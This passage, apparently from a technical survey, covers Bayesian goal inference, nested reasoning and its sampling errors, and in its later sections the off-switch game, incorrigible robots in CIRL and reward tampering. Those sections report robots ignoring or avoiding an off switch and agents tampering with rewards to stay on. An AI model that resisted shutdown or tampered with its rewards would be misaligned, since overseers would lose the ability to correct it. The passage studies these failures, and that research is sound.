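SIPS has a clearer advantage when plans fail. In one example, an agent uses its only key on a door near the blue gem before collecting the two other keys it needs, and gets stuck. SIPS correctly infers that the agent wanted the blue gem. Plan recognition returns equal probabilities for all three gems because it assumes the agent's goal is still achievable. The softmax baseline favours the red gem.

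Eight people also judged the agent's goal at regular intervals along ten paths, six of which were inefficient or failed. Their average judgements correlated at 0.89 with those of SIPS and 0.51 with those of the oracle. This was a small pilot study, and matching people's judgements doesn't show that SIPS's inferences are correct.

Many of the test paths came from the same agent program that SIPS assumes, with the same settings. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested SIPS on paths from other sources to see how much this mattered. On paths from five people, SIPS ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in Doors, Keys & Gems and 73% in Block Words. When the agent in Block Words used a cruder estimate of distance than SIPS assumed, accuracy fell from 87% to 43%.

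### Search inside the inference engine

Computing each likelihood in inverse planning requires planning, so the inference engine has to search as well as calculate probabilities. Small planning errors can compound into a large error about the goal. Suppose every action's value is guaranteed to be correct to within 0.1. With alpha at 1, the softmax probability of one action could be wrong by a factor of e^0.2, or about 1.22. Over 20 observed actions, the likelihood of a goal could be wrong by a factor of about 55.

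This concern applies to the baseline, whose model assumes accurate values, so stopping value iteration too early is an error in the engine. In SIPS, the limited search is part of the model, so a search that stops after 38 states isn't an approximation to a better one. Even if SIPS were proven to compute the correct posterior, real people might not search the way its planner does.

Inference becomes nested when agents reason about each other. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) uses a programming language called memo for such cases. In one example, Zoe meets Ali in a bar, infers where he probably works, and uses this to guess which bar he will choose the next day. Predicting her guess requires modeling her inference about Ali, which depends on how he chooses a bar.

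### Temptation and false beliefs

Limited search is only one reason people fail to get what they want. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day but wants to quit. An observer that assumes that people's mistakes are random would conclude that this person prefers smoking, and would still predict their behaviour well.

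The paper models this kind of inconsistency with hyperbolic discounting, which divides the utility of an outcome d steps away by 1 + kd. Suppose k is 1, a doughnut is worth 6 to Alice and a meal at a vegetarian café is worth 10. When the doughnut shop is three steps away and the café five, the doughnut has a discounted value of 6/4 = 1.5 and the meal 10/6 = 1.67, so she sets off for the café, on a route that passes the doughnut shop. When she reaches the shop's door, the doughnut is worth 6 and the meal, still two steps away, is worth only 10/3 = 3.33, so she goes in.

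The paper calls Alice a Naive agent because she doesn't foresee that she will change her mind. A Sophisticated agent foresees the change and may take a longer route to avoid the shop. In WebPPL, the two differ by a single argument, the delay used when simulating future choices. The Naive agent keeps increasing the delay, as though it were still looking ahead from the start. The Sophisticated agent resets it to zero because that is the delay it will use when it actually makes each choice.

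The observer's program jointly infers the agent's utilities, beliefs, discount rate, noise and type. A few actions are often consistent with several explanations. An agent who takes a detour to the café might be avoiding temptation, or might have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed.

Evans and colleagues compared the program's inferences with those of people in three experiments:

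- In the first, 120 people knew that the agent had accurate beliefs and had already seen it show a preference for the café. They rated temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation of its route.
- In the second, 71 people without this background wrote their own explanations. They and the program agreed on the three most likely kinds, with false beliefs and simple preferences ahead of temptation.
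- In the third, 50 people saw an agent choose the doughnut shop twice and the café once. The program gave a probability of 59% that the agent preferred the café, and 54% of the people thought so too. A model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts.

The third result has a margin of error of seven percentage points, so people may have been evenly split. All three experiments used human judgement as the standard because there was no way to check the imaginary agent's true preferences. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard is a priority.

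### Too many goals to list

SIPS and its baselines chose among at most 20 possible goals, but people can have far more. With G possible goals, a search budget of B and T observed steps, exact inverse planning takes time proportional to G × B × T. Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, tested a way to reduce this time in a harder version of Block Words, where the goal could be any English word that the blocks could spell. Each scenario had between 145 and 807 such words.

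The open-ended SIPS method guesses words from the letters already in place, as a phone's autocomplete does, then uses inverse planning to filter the guesses. If someone puts I on top of N and K, "pink" is a natural guess. If they then put T on top of P, autocomplete would still suggest "pink", but someone spelling that word would have no reason to cover the P. Importance weights, like those used with neural-network proposals, correct for bias in how the guesses are made.

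An experiment with 100 people and 16 scenarios measured how much each method's guesses overlapped with people's, on a scale from 0 to 1. Open-ended SIPS scored 0.33 to 0.36, depending on the number of particles. Exact inference over all the words scored 0.31, and guessing without the filter scored 0.30 to 0.32. Two groups of people scored 0.44 when compared with each other.

Open-ended SIPS was about as accurate as exact inference with a fraction of the computation. It matched people's judgements best with only two particles, partly because people also stick to early guesses when the first few moves are misleading. A system meant to help people might need more particles, since imitating human judgement that closely also reproduces its mistakes. The method also assigns no probability to a word it never proposes, however well that word would explain the moves.

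### Predicting behaviour without a planner

People often follow routines, such as waiting for a green light before crossing a road. An observer can predict such behavior without knowing where they are going. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang et al., 2025) uses this idea in a system called ROTE. A language model is given some of an agent's actions and writes many short Python programs that might have produced them. ROTE then weights the programs by Bayesian inference.

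Each program predicts one action at every step. ROTE gives this action a probability of 1 − ε and divides ε equally among the others. With six actions and ε at 0.1, each wrong prediction makes a program 45 times less likely relative to one that predicted correctly. Two wrong predictions make it about 2,000 times less likely. Once the programs exist, predicting many steps ahead is fast, because no planner runs unless a program contains one.

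Jha and colleagues tested ROTE in Construction, a grid world with coloured blocks, and Partnr, a household simulator. The table compares ROTE with the best other method that uses a language model, which in each case simply prompted the model for the next action.

| Agent and task | ROTE | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted agents in Construction, ten steps ahead | 52% | 34% |
| People in Construction, ten steps ahead | 33% | 18% |
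| Language-model agents in Partnr, next action | 54% | 33% |

Random guessing would score about 17% in Construction, so the best alternative could hardly predict people. Overall, ROTE predicted behavior about as well as human observers did. It was better on repetitive patterns, while people were better on goal-directed tasks such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner.

The comparison with inverse planning is less informative. AutoToM, the method that represented it, had an accuracy of exactly zero with two of the three language models, so those runs probably failed for technical reasons. All three models were also small, with at most 16 billion parameters.

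ROTE predicts actions and doesn't infer goals. Given observations of the agent getting stuck in the maze of gems, it might learn a program for walking to the door and stopping. That program could predict the agent's actions perfectly without indicating that anything had gone wrong.

Other recent systems keep the goals but replace or simplify the planner. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) infers the intention behind a demonstration to a robot, using a finite sample of plans because the full likelihood isn't computable. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) has a language model predict what a person would do under each candidate goal, and compares each prediction with what the person did. *MindZero* (2026) trains a model to output likely goals and their probabilities directly. Researchers could test such a model against exact inference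 on small problems, but proofs about an inference engine would not apply to its answers.

### Why behaviour can't separate goals from mistakes

Even perfect inference on unlimited data can't identify preferences without assumptions about how people choose. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what they want, and a planner p, which turns it into behaviour and includes all their biases. An observer sees only the result, p(R). Alice's stop at the doughnut shop, for example, has at least four explanations:

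| How Alice chooses | What she wants |
|---|---|
| She picks the best option | A doughnut |
| She gives in to temptation | A meal at the café |
| She always picks the worst option | To avoid doughnuts |
| She follows a fixed routine | Nothing in particular |

More observations could help to separate the first two explanations. For example, Alice might choose the café if she had to commit a day in advance. But no amount of behaviour can rule out the third and fourth. A routine can produce any behaviour. And for every planner and reward function that fit the behaviour, the reversed reward function fits equally well when paired with a planner that does the opposite of what its reward function calls for.

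Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour. So whatever an assistant does, its regret (the shortfall from the best possible result) is at least half the worst possible regret under some compatible reward function.

A milder ambiguity remains even if the observer assumes that people choose by softmax, because a reward equal to the logarithm of each action's probability reproduces any behaviour exactly. According to Rawat and Rust, watching the same person in two sufficiently different environments can resolve this ambiguity, up to a constant. Watching more environments can't resolve the ambiguity in the table, because the reversed explanation fits in every environment.

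Preferring simpler explanations doesn't solve the problem either. If simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program, the reversed explanation is almost as simple as the original, since it adds little more than two minus signs. The fixed routine is also short, because it contains little besides the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the explanation people would accept is longer, because it has to specify, for example, how strongly irrelevant numbers affect what someone will pay, and that this effect is a bias while paying more for better chocolate isn't.

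They don't prove this last point, and it is open to doubt. A complicated explanation can be the shortest program that generates the behaviour, just as complicated laws of physics may be part of the shortest description of everything that happens. A preference for simplicity would then count against the fixed routine, but it still wouldn't distinguish the true preferences from their opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what counts as a reasonable goal or a mistake, and that these can't come from behaviour alone. People must share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about each other's mistakes. The systems described above have such assumptions built in. SIPS assumes that agents search towards their goals, and the doughnut model allows only certain biases.

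One proposal is to assume less and learn the biases from data, as in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019). An earlier version, which Armstrong and Mindermann call promising, starts with a planner that is rational apart from random noise and adjusts it to fit a systematically irrational agent. But that starting point is still an assumption about what people are like.

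Known biases can even make preferences easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person keeps away from a hole whichever of two rewards is larger, so an observer learns nothing about the rewards from their route. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, but this helps the observer only if they know about the optimism.

Looking at how someone makes decisions could provide evidence about their goals that their behaviour doesn't. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player with a very strong hand who stays in against a confident opponent. She may want his money and trust the odds, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that he holds the better cards. If she were a program, the code might show which goal she has. A program that wanted the money would estimate its chance of winning from the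 cards and stay in if it was above one half, while one that wanted to flatter him would estimate it from his behaviour and stay in if it was below one half. But this works only if variable names like "chance of winning" are accurate, and a human brain has no such labels.

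## Acting on a model of another agent: pursuit and assistance

An agent that acts on a wrong guess about someone's goal may search the wrong street or unlock the wrong door, whereas an observer with the same wrong guess only makes a wrong prediction. The agent also has to predict how the other person will respond, and that person may be predicting the agent's actions in turn. A program for such an agent needs nested inference, which creates new kinds of error in both the inference engine and the program.

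### A chaser that imagines a runner

Seaman, van de Meent and Wingate (2018), in *Nested Reasoning About Autonomous Agents Using Probabilistic Programs*, wrote a pursuit game on a map of Bremen. A runner crosses the city between two of ten places, and a chaser with a 45-degree field of view tries to spot the runner. The chaser knows neither where the runner started nor where the runner is going. It assumes the worst case, in which the runner always knows where the chaser is, perhaps from a police scanner. In simplified form, the chaser's program looks like this:

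```
naive_chaser(past):
    return route(last(past), random_place())

runner(past):
    path = route(random_place(), random_place())
    imagined = naive_chaser(past)
    factor(-alpha * time_visible(path, past + imagined))
    return path

chaser(past):
    path = route(last(past), random_place())
    target = runner(past)
    factor(alpha * time_visible(target, path))
    return first_step(path)
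```

The function `route` is a randomised path planner, so it can return different routes between the same two places. The innermost function describes a chaser who heads for a random place. The runner imagines such a chaser and prefers routes that stay out of the chaser's sight. The real chaser imagines such a runner and prefers routes that would bring the runner into view. After each step, the chaser discards the rest of its plan and runs the whole program again.

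Seaman and colleagues compared this chaser with a simpler one that expects the runner to take any route at random. They ran each combination of chaser and runner 50 times and counted how often the chaser spotted the runner:

| | Naive runner | Evasive runner |
|---|---|---|
| Chaser expects a naive runner | 98% | 36% |
| Chaser expects an evasive runner | 98% | 56% |

Most short routes cross the centre of the map, so the simpler chaser goes there. The evasive runner takes a longer way round the edge of the city and usually escapes. A chaser that expects this searches the less visible streets and does better, although with so few runs the 95% confidence interval for the 20-point improvement is about 1 to 39 points. Underestimating the runner hurt the chaser's results more than overestimating it, which did no harm. A runner that anticipated the better chaser might escape it in the same way,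 but the experiments didn't include one.

Each extra level of reasoning multiplies the computation. At each step, the engine draws K routes for the chaser and L possible runners for each route. In one set of tests, K × L was fixed at 2,048, so an episode of 28 steps needed 57,344 runner routes. Testing seven ways of dividing this budget, with ten episodes each, took just over 4 million runner routes. The program limits computation at the innermost level by having each runner imagine only one chaser. If each runner imagined 16, the engine would need 16 times as many routes at that level.

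### Errors from sampling inside sampling

The chaser's program treats reward as evidence, weighting each route by the exponential of the time one particular runner would be in view. Like the agent that conditions on success, it therefore favours gambles. To maximise the expected time in view, it would have to average over runners before applying the exponential. Seaman and colleagues point out that this would require nested Monte Carlo estimation, which their method avoids.

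Rainforth, Cornish and colleagues (2017), in *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators*, analyse what goes wrong in such calculations. The quantity to estimate has the form

$$I = \mathbb{E}_y\big[f(y, \gamma(y))\big], \qquad \gamma(y) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\phi(y,z)\big]$$

Here y could be a route for the chaser, z a possible runner, φ the time in view and f the exponential. The engine draws N values of y. For each, it estimates γ(y) by averaging M values of φ, then applies f to the estimate.

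The estimate of γ(y) is unbiased, but applying f to it generally gives a biased estimate of f(γ(y)). The exponential curves upwards, so an estimate that is too high raises the weight by more than one that is too low by the same amount reduces it, and the weight is too high on average. Functions that curve downwards, such as the logarithm, give results that are too low on average. If f is linear, there is no bias.

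The earlier choice between a sure reward of 3 and an even chance of 5 or 0 shows how large the bias can be. The gamble's expected reward is 2.5, so softmax with alpha at 1 should give it a weight of e^2.5, or 12.2. Suppose the engine doesn't know the expected reward and estimates it from M simulated gambles each time:

| Inner samples (M) | Average weight of the gamble | Probability of gambling |
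|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.7 | 78.8% |
| 2 | 43.4 | 68.4% |
| 10 | 16.6 | 45.2% |
| 100 | 12.6 | 38.5% |
| Exact average | 12.2 | 37.8% |

With one inner sample, the agent behaves exactly as if it had conditioned on success. A programmer could write the correct softmax agent and still get one that counts on luck, because the engine used too few inner samples. Increasing the number of outer samples, N, only makes the engine converge more closely on the wrong probability.

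Both N and M have to grow. Rainforth and colleagues prove that for a smooth f the mean squared error shrinks at least as fast as 1/N + 1/M². For a large budget, N should grow in proportion to M², so a million inner samples might be divided into 10,000 groups of 100. If f has sharp corners, as it does when an agent takes the larger of two estimates, the guaranteed rate is only 1/N + 1/M, and N and M should grow in proportion to each other. Errors fell at the predicted rates in their tests, and keeping M fixed led to a wrong answer. The best division for a limited budget varied from problem to problem.

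Deeper nesting slows convergence further. To reduce the mean squared error by a factor of ten, ordinary sampling needs ten times as many samples. At the best guaranteed rates for smooth functions, one level of nesting needs about 32 times as many, two levels 100 times and three levels 316 times.

Thresholds cause a similar problem. In one of the paper's examples, a clinic simulates each patient's response to chemotherapy and offers treatment if the estimated chance of success is high enough. The clinic's managers want to know how many patients they will treat under this rule. Sampling error puts some patients on the wrong side of the threshold, so simulating more patients won't give the right total unless the number of simulations per patient also rises. The program that discharged patients on the basis of 20 samples had the same weakness.

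Nested problems are easier to solve when y has only a few possible values, because the engine can keep a running estimate of γ for each value and improve it throughout the calculation. The error then shrinks as fast as in ordinary sampling. This would work for an agent choosing between two restaurants, but not for a chaser with infinitely many possible routes.

Rainforth and colleagues conclude that an inference engine sampling from one query inside another must do more work on each inner call as the number of calls grows. None of the probabilistic programming systems of the time did this, although many let users nest queries freely. A proof that one of these systems converged on ordinary programs would not have covered programs in which agents model other agents.

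### A language that rules out mind reading

Even exact inference gives the wrong answer if the program lets an agent use information it doesn't have. *A Domain-Specific Probabilistic Programming Language for Reasoning about Reasoning* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents memo, a language designed to prevent this. In its basic statements, an agent `chooses` an option, `knows` or `observes` a value, or `thinks` that another agent behaves in a certain way. These `thinks` statements can be nested to any depth.

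In an example from *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, Zoe wants to meet Ali but doesn't know which bar he will go to. With Ali's preferences simplified, her program is:

```
Zoe: thinks[
    Ali: chooses(bar in Bars, wpp=popularity(bar))
]
Zoe: chooses(bar in Bars, wpp=exp(E[benefit(bar, Ali.bar)]))
```

`wpp` stands for "with probability proportional to", and `E` takes an average over what Zoe doesn't know. The function `benefit` returns 10 if Zoe and Ali choose the same bar and 0 otherwise. Suppose Ali goes to the Tavern 70% of the time and the Lounge 30%. Zoe's expected utility is 7 at the Tavern and 3 at the Lounge, so she goes to the Tavern 98% of the time and meets Ali 69% of the time.

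A programmer using WebPPL might instead write:

```
var ali = categorical([0.7, 0.3], ['Tavern', 'Lounge']);
var zoe = uniformDraw(['Tavern', 'Lounge']);
factor(zoe === ali ? 10 : 0);
return zoe === ali;
```

WebPPL runs this program and returns a 99.995% chance that they meet. The `factor` line rewards each combination in which the two choices match, as if Zoe could see where Ali had gone before she chose. If the program returns Zoe's choice instead, she goes to the Tavern only 70% of the time and would actually meet Ali 58% of the time. The faulty program therefore overstates her chance of success and gives worse advice than a correct one would. It makes the same mistake as the pursuit algorithm that Tolpin and Dobkin criticised.

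The equivalent mistake in memo is to leave out the `E`. The compiler rejects the program because Zoe's choice would depend on `Ali.bar`, which she doesn't know. *Theories of Mind as Languages of Thought for Thought about Thought* (Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and Tenenbaum) gives the rule behind this check: an agent must know the value of any expression that determines the probabilities of its choice. The paper also describes the opposite case, in which Zoe wants to avoid Ali. A WebPPL program that conditions on their being in different bars gives a 0% chance of meeting, as if Zoe could control where Ali goes.

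WebPPL has no concept of an agent, so it can't distinguish Zoe's choice from her uncertainty about Ali's. A careful programmer can still write the correct model in WebPPL by computing the average in an inner inference, as the restaurant agent does. With memo, nobody has to check each program for this mistake by hand. The type checker in ProbZelus offers similar protection for a robot's controller.

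The check depends on what the programmer writes about each agent's knowledge. If the programmer writes that Zoe knows where Ali is, and she doesn't, the program still compiles. It also compiles if Zoe's beliefs about Ali are false, as it should, because people have false beliefs. The compiler can't distinguish a false belief that the programmer intended from the programmer's own mistake about Ali.

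Chandra and colleagues also designed memo to run fast, by translating programs into array calculations that graphics processors can run in parallel. According to MIT's *memo Helps Researchers Model How Minds Think About Other Minds*, some models run at least 3,000 times faster, with as little as a third of the code. memo's page on PyPI, a repository of Python software, describes a 15-line POMDP solver that runs as fast as a hand-optimised 200-line one. But finding the best policy for an agent that tracks other agents' beliefs is at least as hard as planning in a POMDP for a limited number of steps, and faster hardware doesn't change how quickly the computation grows with the size of the problem.

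### Helping someone whose goal is uncertain

The agents in a pursuit have opposing goals, whereas the person and the assistant in an assistance game share a goal that only the person knows. The assistant has to infer the goal from what the person does or says, and a wrong guess is equally bad for both. Solving the game fully means finding the best strategies for both players together, which is usually impractical. If the assistant instead uses a fixed model of how people behave, the game becomes a POMDP in which the goal is part of the hidden state.

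*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach in a system called CLIPS. The system models the person as making a joint plan for both players, carrying out their own part by softmax choice and sometimes describing part of the plan aloud. This avoids the deep nesting of the pursuit game, because the modeled person expects the assistant to follow the plan and doesn't reason about the assistant's beliefs.

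For each possible goal g, CLIPS computes a joint plan π_g and updates the goal's probability using both actions and words:

$$P(g \mid \text{evidence}) \propto P(g) \prod_t P(a^h_t \mid s_t, \pi_g)\, P(u_t \mid s_t, \pi_g)$$

Here a^h is the person's action and u is what they say. To compute the last factor, CLIPS lists short commands that the person might give under the plan, and a language model estimates how likely the person's words are given each command. "Can you pass me the red key?" is ambiguous if there are three red keys, but the person's route may suggest that they want the yellow gem, which only one of the keys helps them reach.

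The formula leaves out the assistant's own actions. If CLIPS treated them as evidence of the person's goal, an assistant that had not yet moved could infer that the plan didn't need its help, since it would otherwise have moved, and that the person must therefore want something they can get alone. The assistant could then remain idle indefinitely.

CLIPS chooses the action with the lowest expected cost across all the goals. Suppose someone asks CLIPS to unlock a red door, there are two red doors, and the person is equally likely to want the green gem or the blue one. Unlocking the first door leaves 3 steps to the green gem but 12 to the blue one, or 7.5 on average. Unlocking the second leaves 5 steps to either gem, so CLIPS unlocks the second door.

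Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 problems in a two-player version of the maze with doors, keys and gems, and 25 in a simulated household with 6 to 12 possible tasks. In one household problem, the person puts three plates on a table and asks for forks and knives, and the assistant has to work out that it should bring three of each. The table gives the average probability each method assigned to the true goal, the share of its chosen actions that were right, and the length of its plans relative to those of CLIPS:

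| Method | Maze: true goal | Maze: right actions | Maze: plan length | Household: true goal | Household: right actions | Household: plan length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 74% | 97% | 1.00 | 63% | 87% | 1.00 |
| Words only | 55% | 90% | 1.26 | 37% | 59% | 1.33 |
| Actions only | 31% | 43% | 1.68 | 25% | 61% | 1.30 |
| Literal reading of the instruction | – | 65% | 1.55 | – | 64% | 1.48 |
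| GPT-4V | 29% | 39% | – | – | – | – |

In the maze, the literal method is the version that looks for the most efficient way to satisfy the words. GPT-4V, a 2023 model, worked from a single image without examples, so its result is weak evidence about current models. A hundred people also judged the maze problems. They gave the true goal an average probability of 67%, and 83% of the actions they chose were correct. Their average judgements correlated with those of CLIPS at 0.93 for goals and 0.96 for actions.

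These results partly depend on the simulated person who completed each task with the assistant. This person normally followed a joint plan of the kind CLIPS assumes. Real people might not take the assistant into account when they plan, or might change their minds halfway through.

CLIPS also can't plan to ask a question. Its rule for choosing actions assumes that the goal will be known after the next step, so gathering information adds nothing to an action's score. In the tiger problem, the same rule would score listening at −1 + 10 = 9, because it assumes the agent will know the right door afterwards. If the agent could also wait, with a penalty of 0.5, the rule would score waiting at 9.5 and the agent would wait forever. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest planning over future beliefs instead, which would let an assistant weigh the penalty for asking a question against the mistakes the answer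 could prevent.

CLIPS does exact inference by listing every possible goal, which limits it to small problems. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues removed this limit in *AssistanceZero* (2025), where an assistant helps someone build structures in Minecraft, with more than 10^400 possible goals. Their method extends AlphaZero, which combines a search through future moves with a neural network. The network predicts the person's actions and the rewards, which the search uses to plan under uncertainty. The assistant outperformed those trained by standard reinforcement learning or by imitation, and people who worked with it needed fewer actions to finish their buildings. But a proof about exact inference would no longer apply, because the assistant's beliefs about the goal come from a trained network.

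### Why an uncertain robot keeps its off switch

The assistance game also gives a possible reason for an AI system to let people switch it off. Russell and his colleagues set out the argument in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016). A robot is considering an action whose utility U to a person is uncertain. It can act at once without consulting the person, switch itself off for a utility of 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the off switch.

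Suppose the robot believes the action is worth 10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. The person knows which value is true and always decides correctly.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good | If the action is harmful | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −20 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose the action and wait | 10 | 0 | 8 |

Waiting is best, even though the robot thinks the action is probably good. Waiting has an expected utility 4 higher than acting at once, because there is a 20% chance of harm and the person would prevent the resulting loss of 20. The robot waits because the person's decision contains information about the utility it is trying to maximise, not because it has a separate instinct to obey.

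In general, if the person allows an action of utility U with probability π(U), the robot's incentive to wait is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}$$

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person is rational, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot believes the action could be either good or harmful. If the robot is certain about U, it gains nothing by waiting for a rational person and loses by waiting for anyone who might choose wrongly.

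If the person makes the wrong decision with probability ε, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 × (1 − ε) − 0.2 × 20 × ε, or 8 − 12ε. The robot waits if the person is wrong less than a third of the time. Now suppose the robot has learned more and thinks the action is good with probability 0.99. Acting at once is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1ε, so the robot waits only if the person is wrong less than 2% of the time.

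A robot can therefore become less willing to accept correction as it becomes more confident. People would sometimes want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that shouldn't offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends the analysis to a robot that learns about a person's preferences from a signal. It proves that, if the person's rationality is limited, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

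*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a robot that is too uncertain defers so often that it is of little use. The basic game also leaves out the value of the person's time. If each decision the person made lowered the robot's payoff by 1, the robot that is 99% confident would act without asking even a perfectly rational person, because waiting would gain it only 0.2.

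### When the model of the person is wrong

The theorem assumes that the robot's beliefs about the person's utility are correct given the evidence. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what can happen when they are not. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for the assistance game.) In its example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person knows the risky action's value and tells the robot what to do. One robot in ten has a sign error in its reward function, so it believes the risky action is worth either 2 or 54.

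A faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the person tells it. This causes the loss of 50 in 5% of all cases, which lowers the average by 2.5. Even if everything else goes as well as possible, the average is −1.05.

Adding an off switch that the robot is free to ignore doesn't help. The faulty robot believes that carrying on is worth at least 2 and switching off is worth 0, so under its model no rational person would press the switch. It also assumes that people occasionally make mistakes, so when someone does press the switch, it concludes that the press was a mistake. This inference is correct given the robot's program. But the program includes no possible world in which switching off is better, so pressing the switch again can't change the robot's decision.

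Carey then considers a robot that developers have hard-coded to shut down on command. The person can order the safe action and press the switch if the robot disobeys, for an average of 0.9. This works until the robot finds a way to avoid the situation in which the switch is available. Rewarding the robot for shutting down can instead make it shut down even when it is working properly. Another idea is to make shutting down worth exactly what the robot would have earned by continuing. The robot then leaves the switch alone if avoiding it would slightly reduce its reward, but avoids it if doing so would slightly increase its reward, for example by letting it reuse the switch's parts.

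This objection is serious because an off switch is mainly meant to work when other safeguards have failed. Errors in the robot's prior or discount rate could have the same effect as the sign error. To rule out all such errors, the developers would have to get the whole model right, and then they would have less need of the switch. Carey would prefer a guarantee that depends on one small verified module.

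One reply is that disobedience can be a benefit. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a disagreement about this between Carey and Smitha Milli's group. Milli's group proved that a robot with correct beliefs does at least as well on average by departing from a person's orders as by following them. This answers the worry that obedient robots will repeat people's mistakes, but it assumes that the robot's beliefs are correct, which Carey questions.

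Milli's group also proposed a test for a bad model, in which the robot follows orders for a fixed number of steps and checks how accurately its model predicts them before relying on its own judgement. This could catch a robot whose model treats ordinary instructions as constant mistakes. It would be less useful for errors that affect only rare situations, since the person may give no relevant orders during the trial. Carey replies that a system protected against some kinds of modelling error will still resist correction when it has others.

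*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) accepts that uncertainty about reward must be specified appropriately and that too much of it hurts performance. It also suggests testing other mechanisms, including changes to a system's beliefs or rewards that make it more willing to accept shutdown.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) replaces the single reward function with separate rewards in strict order of priority. It considers agents that can shut themselves down and can also tamper with their own rewards. Tampering replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice as high as any the agent could normally earn, so an agent that maximises total reward has a strong reason to tamper and then stay on. The paper proves that no single reward function can meet all five of the standard criteria for accepting correction in every problem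 of this kind. With separate rewards, the agent considers shutdown, tampering and catastrophic actions first and then its task, so no gain on the task can outweigh a shutdown command. Developers would still have to make sure that the agent recognises the command and predicts which actions would interfere with it, but a sign error in the task reward could no longer override the command.

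## Bayesian predictors as the basis of an agent or as a veto on one

The robots in the off-switch games use the same program to predict what people want and to choose what to do, so a fault in the predictions can also disable the safeguard. Several proposals for very capable AI start instead with a predictor that people have some reason to trust. An agent could search for the plans the predictor rates highest, or stay close to the behaviour it predicts from people. Or the predictor could only veto another system's plans. Any real predictor makes some mistakes, and a strong search for good plans can find them.

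### The optimizer's curse

Suppose an agent compares n plans that are all worth exactly 0. Its estimate of each plan has an independent error that follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. None of the estimates is biased, but the agent picks the plan with the highest estimate, which here is the plan with the largest error. The average size of that error is

$$n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\phi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx$$

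where φ(x) is the probability density of an error of x and Φ(x)^(n−1) is the probability that the other errors are all smaller. The factor n appears because any of the plans could come out on top.

| Number of plans | Average overestimate of the chosen plan |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 |

James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006, and the figure for three plans comes from one of their examples, quoted in *Optimizer's curse*. Smith and Winkler (2007) confirm in a correction to their paper that the average disappointment is smaller when the true values differ. A plan can then have the highest estimate because it is better, not only because its value was overestimated.

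The statistics blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) stresses that the curse lies in the inflated estimate and not in the decision, which is true when all the estimates are equally reliable. When they are not, the decision can be worse too, because the search favours the plans the agent understands least. Suppose the agent can choose a familiar plan that it knows is worth 1 or any of 100 unfamiliar plans that are each worth 0. The highest estimate among the unfamiliar plans averages 2.5, so the agent almost always picks one of them and gets 0.

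### When exact inference removes the curse

Bayesian inference can correct for this. Smith and Winkler's remedy, described in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, is to put a prior on the true values and choose the plan with the highest posterior mean. Given the data D, the posterior mean of plan i is V_i = E[u_i | D], where u_i is its true value. The agent's choice i* depends only on the data, so

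$$\mathbb{E}[u_{i^*} \mid D] = V_{i^*}$$

The chosen plan is worth, on average, exactly what the agent expects, however many plans it compared.

For example, suppose the true values of 100 plans follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the errors in the agent's estimates follow the same distribution. The highest estimate is then 3.55 on average. The posterior mean of each plan's value is half its estimate, so the agent expects 1.77 on average from the plan with the highest estimate, which is also what it gets on average.

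This depends on having the right prior, as *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out. If the agent believes the true values have a standard deviation of 2, it multiplies each estimate by 0.8 instead of 0.5. It then expects 2.84 from the best plan and still gets 1.77.

Approximate inference brings the curse back even when the program is correct. The earlier action, with its 1% chance of a hidden hazard, normally yields 5 but is worth −5.05 on average. If the engine draws 100 samples from the exact posterior, it has a 37% chance of missing the hazard and valuing the action at 5. If the agent chooses between a safe action worth 4 and ten actions like this one, each with its own hazard and samples, there is a 99% chance that at least one dangerous action looks better than the safe one. A test of the engine on randomly chosen actions would still find an error rate of only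 37%.

The agent can guard against this kind of error by drawing new samples for the winning action before taking it. With 1,000 new samples, the engine would miss the hazard about once in 23,000 attempts. But the new samples come from the same program, so they can't reveal a hazard that the program leaves out.

### Staying close to an imitator

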